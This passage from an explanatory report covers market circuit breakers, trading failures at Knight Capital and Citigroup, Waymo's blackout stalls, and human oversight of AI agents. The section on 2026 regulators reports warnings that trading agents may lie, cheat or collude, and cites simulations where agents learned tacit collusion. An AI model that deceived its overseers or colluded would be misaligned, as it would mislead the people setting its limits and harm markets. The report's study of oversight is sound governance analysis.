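The halts also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $95 reopens at $70 because hardly anyone is bidding. With the wider opening band of 10%, it cannot trade above $77. Buyers who know what it is worth push it to $77, which triggers a five-minute pause. If the auction that ends the pause also has limits and reopens the fund at $77, the next ceiling is $84.70, and the one after that is $93.17. The fund then needs three pauses, or more than 15 minutes, to return to $95, a price everyone could have worked out at the start. During the pauses, dealers cannot trade the fund to offset their risk in other funds.

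The unopened shares explain only some of the extreme price swings. The SEC staff also found such swings in a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, whose holdings do not depend on the NYSE's opening, so ordinary panic and thin trading must have contributed.

People in the industry agreed that the bands needed to change but not how. The NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* argued that the morning had exposed the need for further reform across the market. Over the next few years the exchanges made several changes:

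- If the listing exchange cannot match buyers and sellers after a pause, it now extends the pause and widens the range of acceptable prices, instead of reopening at a bad price and halting again.
- Other venues have to wait until the listing exchange reopens the share.
- A share that has no opening trade takes its first band from the previous day's close. Before, the band could come from the midpoint between a few unreliable bids and offers.
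- The NYSE stopped accepting stop orders, and exchanges later abandoned the double-width bands at the opening.

In December 2017 economists at the SEC (2017) were still publishing consultants' exploratory work on how the halts had affected linked options and futures.

This is the cycle that defenders of advance limits describe, in which people set a rule, inspect its effects and revise it. It took more than two years for a bad enough morning to expose the fault, and the main repairs took about as long again. Investors who sold their funds at the bottom bore the losses. The bands were themselves a repair made after the 2010 flash crash, and they failed in a way nobody had designed for, because a limit that is sound for each share separately can make a basket of shares impossible to price.

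### Market-wide halts in China and the United States

Price bands apply to one share at a time, while a market-wide halt stops nearly all trading when an index falls too far. The United States had a rule for such halts on 6 May 2010, but the Dow Jones index fell about 9% at its worst, short of the 10% threshold. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have caused a halt. From 2013, exchanges used lower thresholds, measured on the S&P 500.

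China introduced its own market-wide trading halts at the start of 2016 and withdrew them after four trading days. It had added the halts to an existing rule that barred most shares from moving more than 10% in a day.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | CSI 300 | S&P 500 |
| First threshold | 5%, a 15-minute halt | 7%, a 15-minute halt |
| Next threshold | 7%, market closes for the day | 13%, another 15-minute halt, then 20%, market closes for the day |
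| Days on which trading stopped | 4 and 7 January | 9, 12, 16 and 18 March |
| After trading resumed | Reached 7% both times, within minutes | Never reached 13% |
| What officials did with the rule | Suspended it from 8 January | Kept it, and made it permanent in 2022 |

On 4 January 2016 the Chinese index fell 5% soon after lunch, which triggered a trading halt. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the exchanges closed for the day. On 7 January the first halt came within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The whole trading day lasted under half an hour. That evening the regulator announced that it would suspend the halt mechanism.

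The US halts were less eventful, and trading resumed on all four days. The S&P 500 still closed down 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March, one percentage point short of another halt. On 18 March it recovered part of its loss by the close. The rule was meant to prevent a disorderly fall, not to stop the market from falling at all, and investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less in a pandemic.

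The distance between the thresholds probably explains part of the contrast. Suppose an index is as likely to rise as to fall and typically moves about two percentage points in an hour, which is extreme but possible in a crisis. With three hours of trading left, there is about a 56% chance that it falls another two points at some time before the close, and about an 8% chance that it falls another six. China would therefore have closed its market much more often than the United States even if the rule had not changed how anyone traded.

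The United States had the same problem in October 1997, when its rules halted trading if the Dow fell 350 points and again if it fell 550. By then those thresholds were only about 4.5% and 7.1%, almost the same as the 5% and 7% China later chose. On 27 October the Dow hit the first threshold and trading stopped for half an hour. About 24 minutes after trading resumed, the index hit the second and the market closed early. The following year, exchanges switched to percentages and moved the thresholds further apart, so this experience was available to China's regulator when it set its own.

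Narrow thresholds don't explain how fast prices fell, though. On the same assumptions, the chance of a two-point fall within seven minutes is well below 1%, and within two minutes it is practically zero. Several things could have driven prices down that quickly. Sellers had built up orders during the halt, the central bank had just set a lower value for the yuan, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week. Many observers also blamed the rule itself.

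### The magnet effect

Anyone who expects trading to halt after a 7% fall and doesn't want to be stuck with shares has a reason to sell when the fall reaches 6%. If enough people do so, their sales push the fall to 7% and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized the argument that traders who fear a halt bring their trades forward, which can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) give a fuller mechanism in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. In an ordinary fall, they can sell gradually and repay their loans. During a halt they cannot sell, and if trading resumed at a much lower price they might owe more than they own, so they have to repay before the halt starts. As the index nears the threshold,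 they sell to pessimistic investors, and the price drops to what the pessimists think the shares are worth.

A regulator who chooses a threshold from past data would then underestimate how often the market will reach it, because nobody was rushing to get out in the years the data cover. The retailer's committee could face a similar problem if it told suppliers that the agent stops ordering at £50,000 a night. Suppliers might rush to submit offers early in the evening, and the agent would reach the cap sooner than its old records suggest.

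The opposing argument is that a halt attracts buyers. A fund manager who sees a price fall 7% may think it is a bargain but need ten minutes to check for news she has missed. If she knows that a pause is coming, she has less reason to withdraw her bids in a panic. A halt also gives lenders time to collect money from borrowers before prices move again.

Evidence is mixed on whether price limits have a magnet effect, in which prices accelerate as they approach the limit. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found this effect near the upper limit in trade-by-trade data from Taiwan, where shares could not move beyond a fixed daily limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weak, although the theory is mainly about panicking sellers. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting about five minutes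 and then traded again.

Those results may be compatible, because the rules differ so much in how long they can keep a trader from trading. In Taiwan, a seller at the lower limit might find no buyer until the next day, while a seller in Spain had to wait a few minutes. China's rule stopped all trading until the next morning. In 2010, Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds, so traders would have had little reason to rush to sell before it took effect. If this explanation is right, the design of a halt matters more than whether one exists, but two studies of different countries with different investors cannot settle the question.

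The March 2020 trading halts are weaker evidence than they appear. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed trading without causing harm, but the group was judging its own rule. On three of the four days, the index fell past the 7% threshold within about five minutes of the opening because bad news had arrived overnight, so traders had almost no time to anticipate the halt and sell before it. The index drifted down to the threshold during the day only on 18 March, and one day is too little to show how traders behave when they can see a halt coming.

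Researchers also struggle to distinguish the magnet effect, in which a price limit draws prices toward it, from ordinary momentum. A price near its limit is usually there because of bad news, and bad news often keeps coming. To isolate the effect, they would need to know how the same price would have moved on the same day without the limit.

### A lending program that only a vote could change

China's regulator could withdraw a bad rule in an evening, but in some automated markets nobody has that power. Compound is a lending program on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some people deposit cryptocurrency, others borrow it, and the program rewards both with a token called COMP. Holders of COMP vote on changes to the program, and no company or official can change its code alone.

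On 30 September 2021, a change they had approved altered how the program distributed rewards. The new code used "greater than" where it needed "greater than or equal to", and some users could suddenly claim far more COMP than they were entitled to. People noticed within hours. Robert Leshner, who founded the company that built Compound, explained that nobody could switch off the distribution and that any correction had to go through a seven-day process. That process allows about two days for review, three for voting, and two more before an approved change takes effect.

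One limit held at first. The faulty part of the program could pay out only the tokens it contained, about 280,000 COMP, then worth between $80 million and $90 million. But a separate reserve refilled it whenever anyone called a public function, which nobody had done for about two months. On 3 October somebody called it, adding about 202,000 tokens worth roughly $65 million and bringing the total at risk to around 480,000 tokens, or about $150 million. Leshner asked recipients to return the money and keep 10% as a reward. He also threatened to report the others to the tax authorities, but later apologised for the threat. Some people returned tokens. A corrected version passed the same voting process and took effect on about 9 October.

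People detected the fault almost at once, but the response delay was seven days and the losses became intolerable within hours, so more frequent monitoring would not have helped.

The delay was reasonable in itself, because it gives users time to read a change and withdraw their money if they dislike it, and it makes it harder for someone who buys up votes to rob the program overnight. But Compound's designers applied the same wait to stopping a payment as to starting one, and the two should be treated differently for the reason that Pressman and Wildavsky's clearances suggest. A small group could already stop deposits and borrowing in an emergency, but nobody had extended that power to the rewards. A power to pause only the rewards would have done users little harm if someone misused it. The error also went uncaught during the review period, even though the code was public.

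### What regulators said about AI agents in 2026

The limits in these cases apply to prices or payments, and they work the same way whether an order comes from a person, a fixed formula or an AI agent, but regulators have started to ask whether they are enough. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June 2026 that trading firms seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her most immediate concern was AI's use in cyberattacks, but she also warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading agents could amplify volatility in a crisis by reacting in the same way to the same trigger, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners or the public want.

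She asked whether markets will need market-wide safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She also said that having a person in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". Her position is close to that of the defenders of advance limits, although she did not propose a rule. The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In April Breeden had said that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

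Andrew Bailey, the governor, was blunter. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* quotes him as saying, about automated trading, that agents may "learn to cheat and learn to lie". The article, written by an executive at a finance software company, uses the warning to argue that permissions, rather than instructions, control an agent. Bailey's concern differs from Breeden's. Herding agents may each follow their instructions, as the sell program did in 2010, but an agent that lies could mislead the people who are supposed to set its limits.

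In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, discussed autonomous AI in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers, especially if agents at different institutions respond to similar information. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, said trading agents could also collude.

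The warnings are mostly about the future. In a survey published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. But these agents mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out, according to the summary in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA's chief executive told Parliament the same month that he was not asking for new powers over AI yet. The FCA confirmed, however, that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses could be very useful, because the price bands of 2013 were in place for two years before anyone discovered what they did to funds.

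Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that firms' own checks are badly out of date because firms usually validate a trading model and then assume that it behaves the same until the next review, whereas an agent that keeps retraining changes in between. Rules that screen each order can stop a forbidden trade, but they do not reveal that the agent's strategy has moved away from the one the firm approved. They report that 88% of finance professionals in an informal LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for AI agents, but respondents chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. They have stronger evidence from public filings, in which only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI also reported a formal policy.

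In a simulation of two trading agents, crowding into similar trades raised the risk of joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data were synthetic, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The mechanism predates AI trading agents. In August 2007, one or more large funds that traded by formula had to sell quickly, and many unconnected funds with similar holdings lost money.

A market-wide halt would respond to a crash of that sort even if no one knew the cause. But a fault at one firm can do great damage without triggering one, as Knight Capital's runaway program did in 2012 and Citigroup's mistaken sale did in 2022. Collusion is even harder to catch with price limits. Aldridge and Krawciw describe research by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which simulated trading agents learned to earn excess profits together without communicating or being told to cooperate. They did this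 partly by reacting less to what they knew, which made prices less informative. A price band would not detect this behavior. To find it, someone would have to compare the orders and profits of several firms over weeks, much as the program in the simulated Cournot markets compared output over several rounds.

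## Can people step in while the system is running?

Trading halts work without anyone watching. When the retailer's agent encounters a situation the committee has listed, however, the software wakes the night manager, who has to take over even though she may not have placed an order herself for years.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people often fail when they have to take over from an automated system. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a process partly because they think its human operator is unreliable, but they leave that same operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they don't know how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails.

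Operators get worse at taking over because they rarely do it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has spent years watching the automatic controls may become inexperienced again. If the process swings after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction. Her knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would have no such experience.

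Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Staff in manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has little information to act on. At the retailer, an operator could take half an hour to catch up, because the agent takes about twenty actions in that time.

People cannot reliably watch a system all the time, because their attention drifts. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happened. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault. If a tank leaks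 slowly, the controller pumps in more liquid and the level looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up.

Operators get less practice at handling failures as automation improves. If the retailer's agent went wrong every week, the night manager would have about fifty chances a year to learn how to respond, but if it went wrong once in five years, she would probably be unprepared for her first failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training. She suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies.

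Her paper is a short review with no experiment of its own. Some of the studies she cites favour automation. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think.

People can keep their skills and still fail to use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias as people accepting even wrong suggestions from a system. A buyer who knows the dairy trade well might approve a bad contract because the agent recommended it. Practice alone would not prevent this, because she already knows enough to reject the contract.

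### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, technicians installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since. When the market opened at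 9:30, the eighth server began sending a continuous stream of orders for customers whose trades were already complete.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the fault did any damage, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees. The emails mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

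After the market opened, Knight's senior staff quickly saw large positions building up in one account. They could not tell where the positions came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was $2 million, but nothing connected it to the router. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. If those positions grew evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second.

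The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing a recent change is a reasonable first response when trouble starts just after it, but here it made the problem worse. Incoming orders still carried the switch, and without the new code, the switch activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

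Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, without first diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An engineer would have wanted to be sure she was right before disconnecting a large broker at the start of the trading day, but each minute she spent making sure would have cost Knight roughly $10 million.

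The failure supports the sceptics' claim that people are too slow to correct a fast system by hand. It does not show that limits set in advance don't work, because the limit that mattered was not connected to anything that could enforce it. One trading group at Knight had a program that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a set amount, but the router had nothing similar.

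Knight's compliance department had also reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the SEC's market access rule, and the chief executive had signed an annual certificate. The reviewers mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. This looks like Frimpong's symbolic expansion, in which visible structures grow faster than control. But the reviews do not seem to have hindered anyone that morning, so they are not evidence that oversight reduced control. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

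### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business had many more automatic controls than Knight, and they blocked most of a far larger trading error. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) both describe the incident. The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

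A trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units instead of the field for value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The screen had a field showing the basket's total value, which should have exposed the error. But it was a bank holiday in Britain and a data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of minus one. The field showed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. The correct total appeared in other fields that the trader did not check.

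At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 from soft blocks. The trader could override the soft warnings or cancel everything, and overrode them without scrolling down. Another box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value | What happened |
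|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | $444 billion | The trader had meant to sell $58 million |
| Soft blocks | $0 stopped | The trader overrode all of them |
| Hard blocks | $248 billion stopped | The software cancelled 58 orders |
| Entry to the trading system | $7 billion stopped | The system rejected orders with missing data or closed markets |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion suspended | Four controls paused 242 orders |
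| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion | Citigroup lost $48 million |

The orders started trading at 8:56:40, and within five minutes an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. About ten minutes after trading began, at 9:07, the trader looked at a separate risk screen, which showed a large and rapidly growing bet against European shares where it should have shown the opposite. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30, three and a half minutes later.

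Two other teams should have noticed first. The team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own traders was on leave and had handed its work to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, it called trading desks and read newswires to find out why. The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

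These layers did not fragment control, since the trader could cancel the order without going through them, but they added very little. A retailer that hired a compliance officer to watch its agent might also gain little if her screen hid most of the alerts and nobody told her what to look for when she covered for someone else.

### The difference between a warning and a hard block

A soft block warns a person, who decides whether to proceed, while a hard block stops the action automatically. At Citigroup, hard blocks were a minority of the messages but stopped more than half of the basket, and the soft blocks stopped none of it.

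The most relevant warning was also the least informative. Citigroup had a soft block on any basket worth more than $100 million, and the $444 billion basket triggered it. The message should have shown the total, but because market data were missing, it showed only that the total could not be found. The same kind of gap had corrupted the value field that the trader relied on, so the two safeguards had a common-cause failure. A well-designed warning would have treated an unknown total as a reason to stop.

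Warnings also become less effective if most of them are false. Suppose a trader sees 500 soft warnings a month and only one in 5,000 points to a real mistake. A trader who overrides every warning is right 99.98% of the time and makes an error about once every ten months on average. Reading each warning carefully would take hours and usually change nothing. The trader at Citigroup was careless, but the pop-up's design made carelessness easy, and both regulators said so.

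Hard blocks stop some sensible orders, and a bank that blocked every order above $50 million could not serve its largest clients. A warning makes sense where the trader may have information the software lacks, such as that a client wants to sell that much. Nobody at the London desk could have had a good reason to sell $444 billion of shares in a morning, so a hard block on a total that large would not have stopped any sensible order. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since 2013. By 2022 it was set at $4 billion, and the London desk introduced the same limit eleven days after the incident.

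Even a $4 billion block would let through a basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended. The hard limit for a single share had been $2 billion, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank had raised that threshold from 5% to 15%. Defenders of advance limits rely on people to revise them, but nobody reviewed this one again until after the incident.

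Citigroup was also lucky in how its program traded. The program sold gradually through the day at close to the average price, so $24.6 billion of orders that no control had suspended were still waiting when the trader cancelled. Knight's router, by contrast, sent its orders as fast as it could. A cap on how quickly a system can act gives people more time to find a mistake, though it doesn't prevent one. The retailer could have its agent release orders in small batches through the night, even if sending them all at ten would be simpler.

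### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Both trading failures happened because people noticed too late or did the wrong thing. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had many cars on the road. The cars sent people requests for help but could not get it quickly enough.

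A Waymo car treats an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog and, in some cases, delays that added to the congestion. In a filing, Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, that some lights had failed by noon and the cars had coped, but that requests rose far above normal from about five in the afternoon.

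A remote support service can cope for hours and then fail when requests surge. Suppose staff can answer 300 requests an hour and the cars normally send 200, so most cars get an answer almost at once. If requests rise to 600 an hour, 300 are still waiting after the first hour, and a car that asks then waits an hour. If demand then returns to normal, the staff can clear only 100 requests of the backlog an hour, so they need three more hours to catch up. In practice the backlog would stop growing sooner, because cars waiting for an answer are stopped in the road and send no new requests.

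Companies can usually plan for requests for help that arrive independently, as when one car meets roadworks and another a flooded street. A power cut makes hundreds of cars request the same help at once, and it can also cut their connection to the people who answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that an outage had knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals, although Waymo attributed the problem to the backlog of requests and did not mention lost connections.

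In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said he saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, because the cars behaved as designed in uncertain situations, but the company had too few people to answer their requests.

Stopping is usually the safe choice for one car, but it was not safe for the city. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that officials at a March hearing cited Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The count is a poor measure of harm, because a two-minute stop on a side street is a nuisance, while the same stop in front of a fire engine may be dangerous. In its own filing to the commission, San Francisco listed three events in which the cars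 directly affected the fire department's response, and said emergency dispatchers had long waits when they tried to reach the company. The city conceded that its records could not give a complete picture.

According to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at the hearing and said the surge in requests had delayed both its help for the cars and its answers to the hotline for emergency crews. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative had refused in January to give state regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets.

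Helping one car at a time may not have been enough either. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled cars were blocking others, so staff would have needed to free them in a particular order. This is difficult with a system that treats each request separately.

During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. Afterwards it started giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had set up the confirmations early in its deployment, and they no longer suited a fleet of this size. The company in effect answered the question once, in advance, for every car. This removes the queue, but a wrong answer will affect every car at the same time.

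### Approving what AI agents do

Makers of AI agents often rely on confirmations too, asking users for permission before the agent edits a file or runs a command. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this wears users out, because they have to judge whether each step is correct, safe and consistent with the plan while trying to do their own work. Agents produce text and actions faster than users can review them, so users start approving requests without paying much attention, which the literature calls approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

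Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's argument a step further. Developers may use approvals to judge or train an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. This mechanism is plausible, but their position paper presents it as a risk and contains no new data. The paper summarises its conclusion as "oversight degrades the overseer", but some of its evidence concerns people who used AI to write essays rather than people supervising agents. No study in the paper follows the same overseers for months to see whether they get worse.

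The paper answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The first part of the reply is stronger. People did learn to supervise autopilots, but they had simulators, licences and strict rules on working hours, which most users of AI agents don't have.

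A high approval rate is poor evidence of whether people are reviewing an agent's requests carefully. Suppose 3% of the requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, and someone who clicked "yes" without looking would approve 100%. In a sample of 50 requests, there is a 22% chance that none is bad, in which case both reviewers would approve all 50. Interruption rates have the same weakness, because they could fall if the agent improved or if its users stopped watching.

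Better measures show whether reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, and planting known errors in the agent's work to see who finds them. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance that employers could misuse. Bainbridge objected to a similar idea, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting the computer. A retailer could reduce both problems by telling its buyers that some orders contain planted errors, removing those orders before they reach a supplier, and using the results only to decide who needs a break or more training.

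Most of their other remedies are meant to use human attention more carefully. An agent could collect related changes into one batch for review. A buyer could write down which supplier she would choose before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not influence her choice. Companies could rotate reviewers and avoid having anyone approve work that they benefit from approving. Users may resist some of this, since early evidence suggests they dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

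Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, studied what the makers and researchers of agents disclose about these controls. They examined 63 public documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how many clearly described each function:

| Function | Documents that described it clearly |
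|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| Checks independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery after a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for affected people to object | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of detail about how agents run, rather than sampling at random, which makes the low counts at the bottom of the table more striking. But an agent may have controls that nobody has described in public, so the audit measures disclosure and cannot show how many agents lack a working stop control. It also contains no data from users.

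Their argument about timing applies more widely. A request for approval that appears after the agent has paid a bill or sent a message "records consent too late". They want the agent to ask before it acts when the action is consequential or hard to reverse, when the agent is very uncertain, or when the action affects someone other than the user. They do not want more requests overall, because those would tire people out. The retailer's agent could reorder milk without asking, but would wake the night manager before signing a year's contract.

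### What a person needs in order to intervene

To step in, people most obviously need information, and in all three cases some existed. Knight's emails identified the function at fault, Citigroup's system generated hundreds of alerts, and Waymo knew that its cars were waiting. But the information has to reach the right person in a form she can use. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators, and recommended displays that show the target value beside the actual one. Knight's screen omitted the limit, so staff had to remember it. A useful alert for the night manager would show that one supplier now has 45% of orders against a limit of 30%, and list the last ten orders that took it there.

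An operator also needs time, and Bainbridge thought the right response depends on how quickly the process goes wrong. If people can leave it alone for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. When failures are somewhat slower, a highly practised operator can make a few rehearsed moves to gain time to think. Knight's staff had no automatic stop and no rehearsed moves.

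The night manager's third need is authority, and she has to know in advance that she may use it. The trader at Citigroup could cancel the order alone and did so within minutes of seeing the error. Knight's technicians had no instructions on when to disconnect the router, and an employee in that position may reasonably fear being blamed for a needless stop more than for a slow one. The retailer could tell its night manager that she may pause the agent whenever she is unsure, and that she won't have to justify it before morning. Some people will overuse this power. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. A few needless pauses are acceptable, though, if a pause does little harm.

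Whether people can stop a running system without much harm depends on having a safe state to return to. In Bainbridge's view, a process that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut itself down, and the difficult cases are those that someone must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. The old code that Knight's team restored as a safe state was itself the source of the fault. A Waymo car that stopped in the middle of a junction was not in a safe state, and needed somewhere to pull over as well as permission to stop.

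For AI agents this may be the hardest need to meet, because one task can mix steps people can undo with steps they can't. An engineer can restore an earlier version of a program in seconds, but cannot recall an email that customers have read. The retailer can avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing with its suppliers that no order is final until seven in the morning. The agent could then work all night, and a buyer who came in at six would still have an hour to cancel its orders.

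## Several controllers at once: power grids and cloud services

At Citigroup, one trader could cancel a bad order alone, but no one person can control a whole power grid. The grid that covers most of eastern North America works like one machine because its generators all turn in step, yet several dozen companies each run a part of it. It usually keeps the power on, so dividing control does not always weaken it. Grids do fail, though, as do cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet, and sometimes they fail because one safeguard undoes the work of another.

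### How a grid holds its frequency

A grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce what customers use from one moment to the next. When customers use more than that, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its target, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. If it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to protect their turbines, and the shortage gets worse. Several layers of control prevent this:

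| Layer | Time scale | Who or what acts | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control | Seconds | A governor on each generator | Stop the frequency from falling further |
| Secondary control | Minutes | A computer in each area's control room | Bring the frequency back to its target |
| Operators | Tens of minutes to hours | People in the control room | Start or reschedule plants so that the faster layers have spare capacity again |
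| Standards | Years | Regulators and industry bodies | Decide how much help each company owes the others |

A governor lets more steam or water into a turbine when it slows. On a typical setting, a generator would go from idle to full output if the frequency fell by 5%, or 3 hertz. A drop of 0.05 hertz therefore makes a 600-megawatt (MW) generator add 10 MW. Nobody has to send it an instruction, because the frequency is almost the same everywhere on the grid and each governor measures it directly.

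Governors deliberately leave the frequency slightly low. Suppose two generators each kept adjusting until their meters read exactly 60 hertz, and one meter read slightly high. The generator with that meter would keep cutting its output while the other kept raising its own, until the first was idle and the second was at full output. Governors avoid this by allowing a small error, like the regulators Ashby described that use small errors to prevent large ones.

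### How neighbouring areas avoid working against each other

Secondary control removes the remaining error. The grid consists of balancing areas, and a computer in each one calculates its area control error (ACE) every few seconds. The North American standard defines it as

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ) − I_ME

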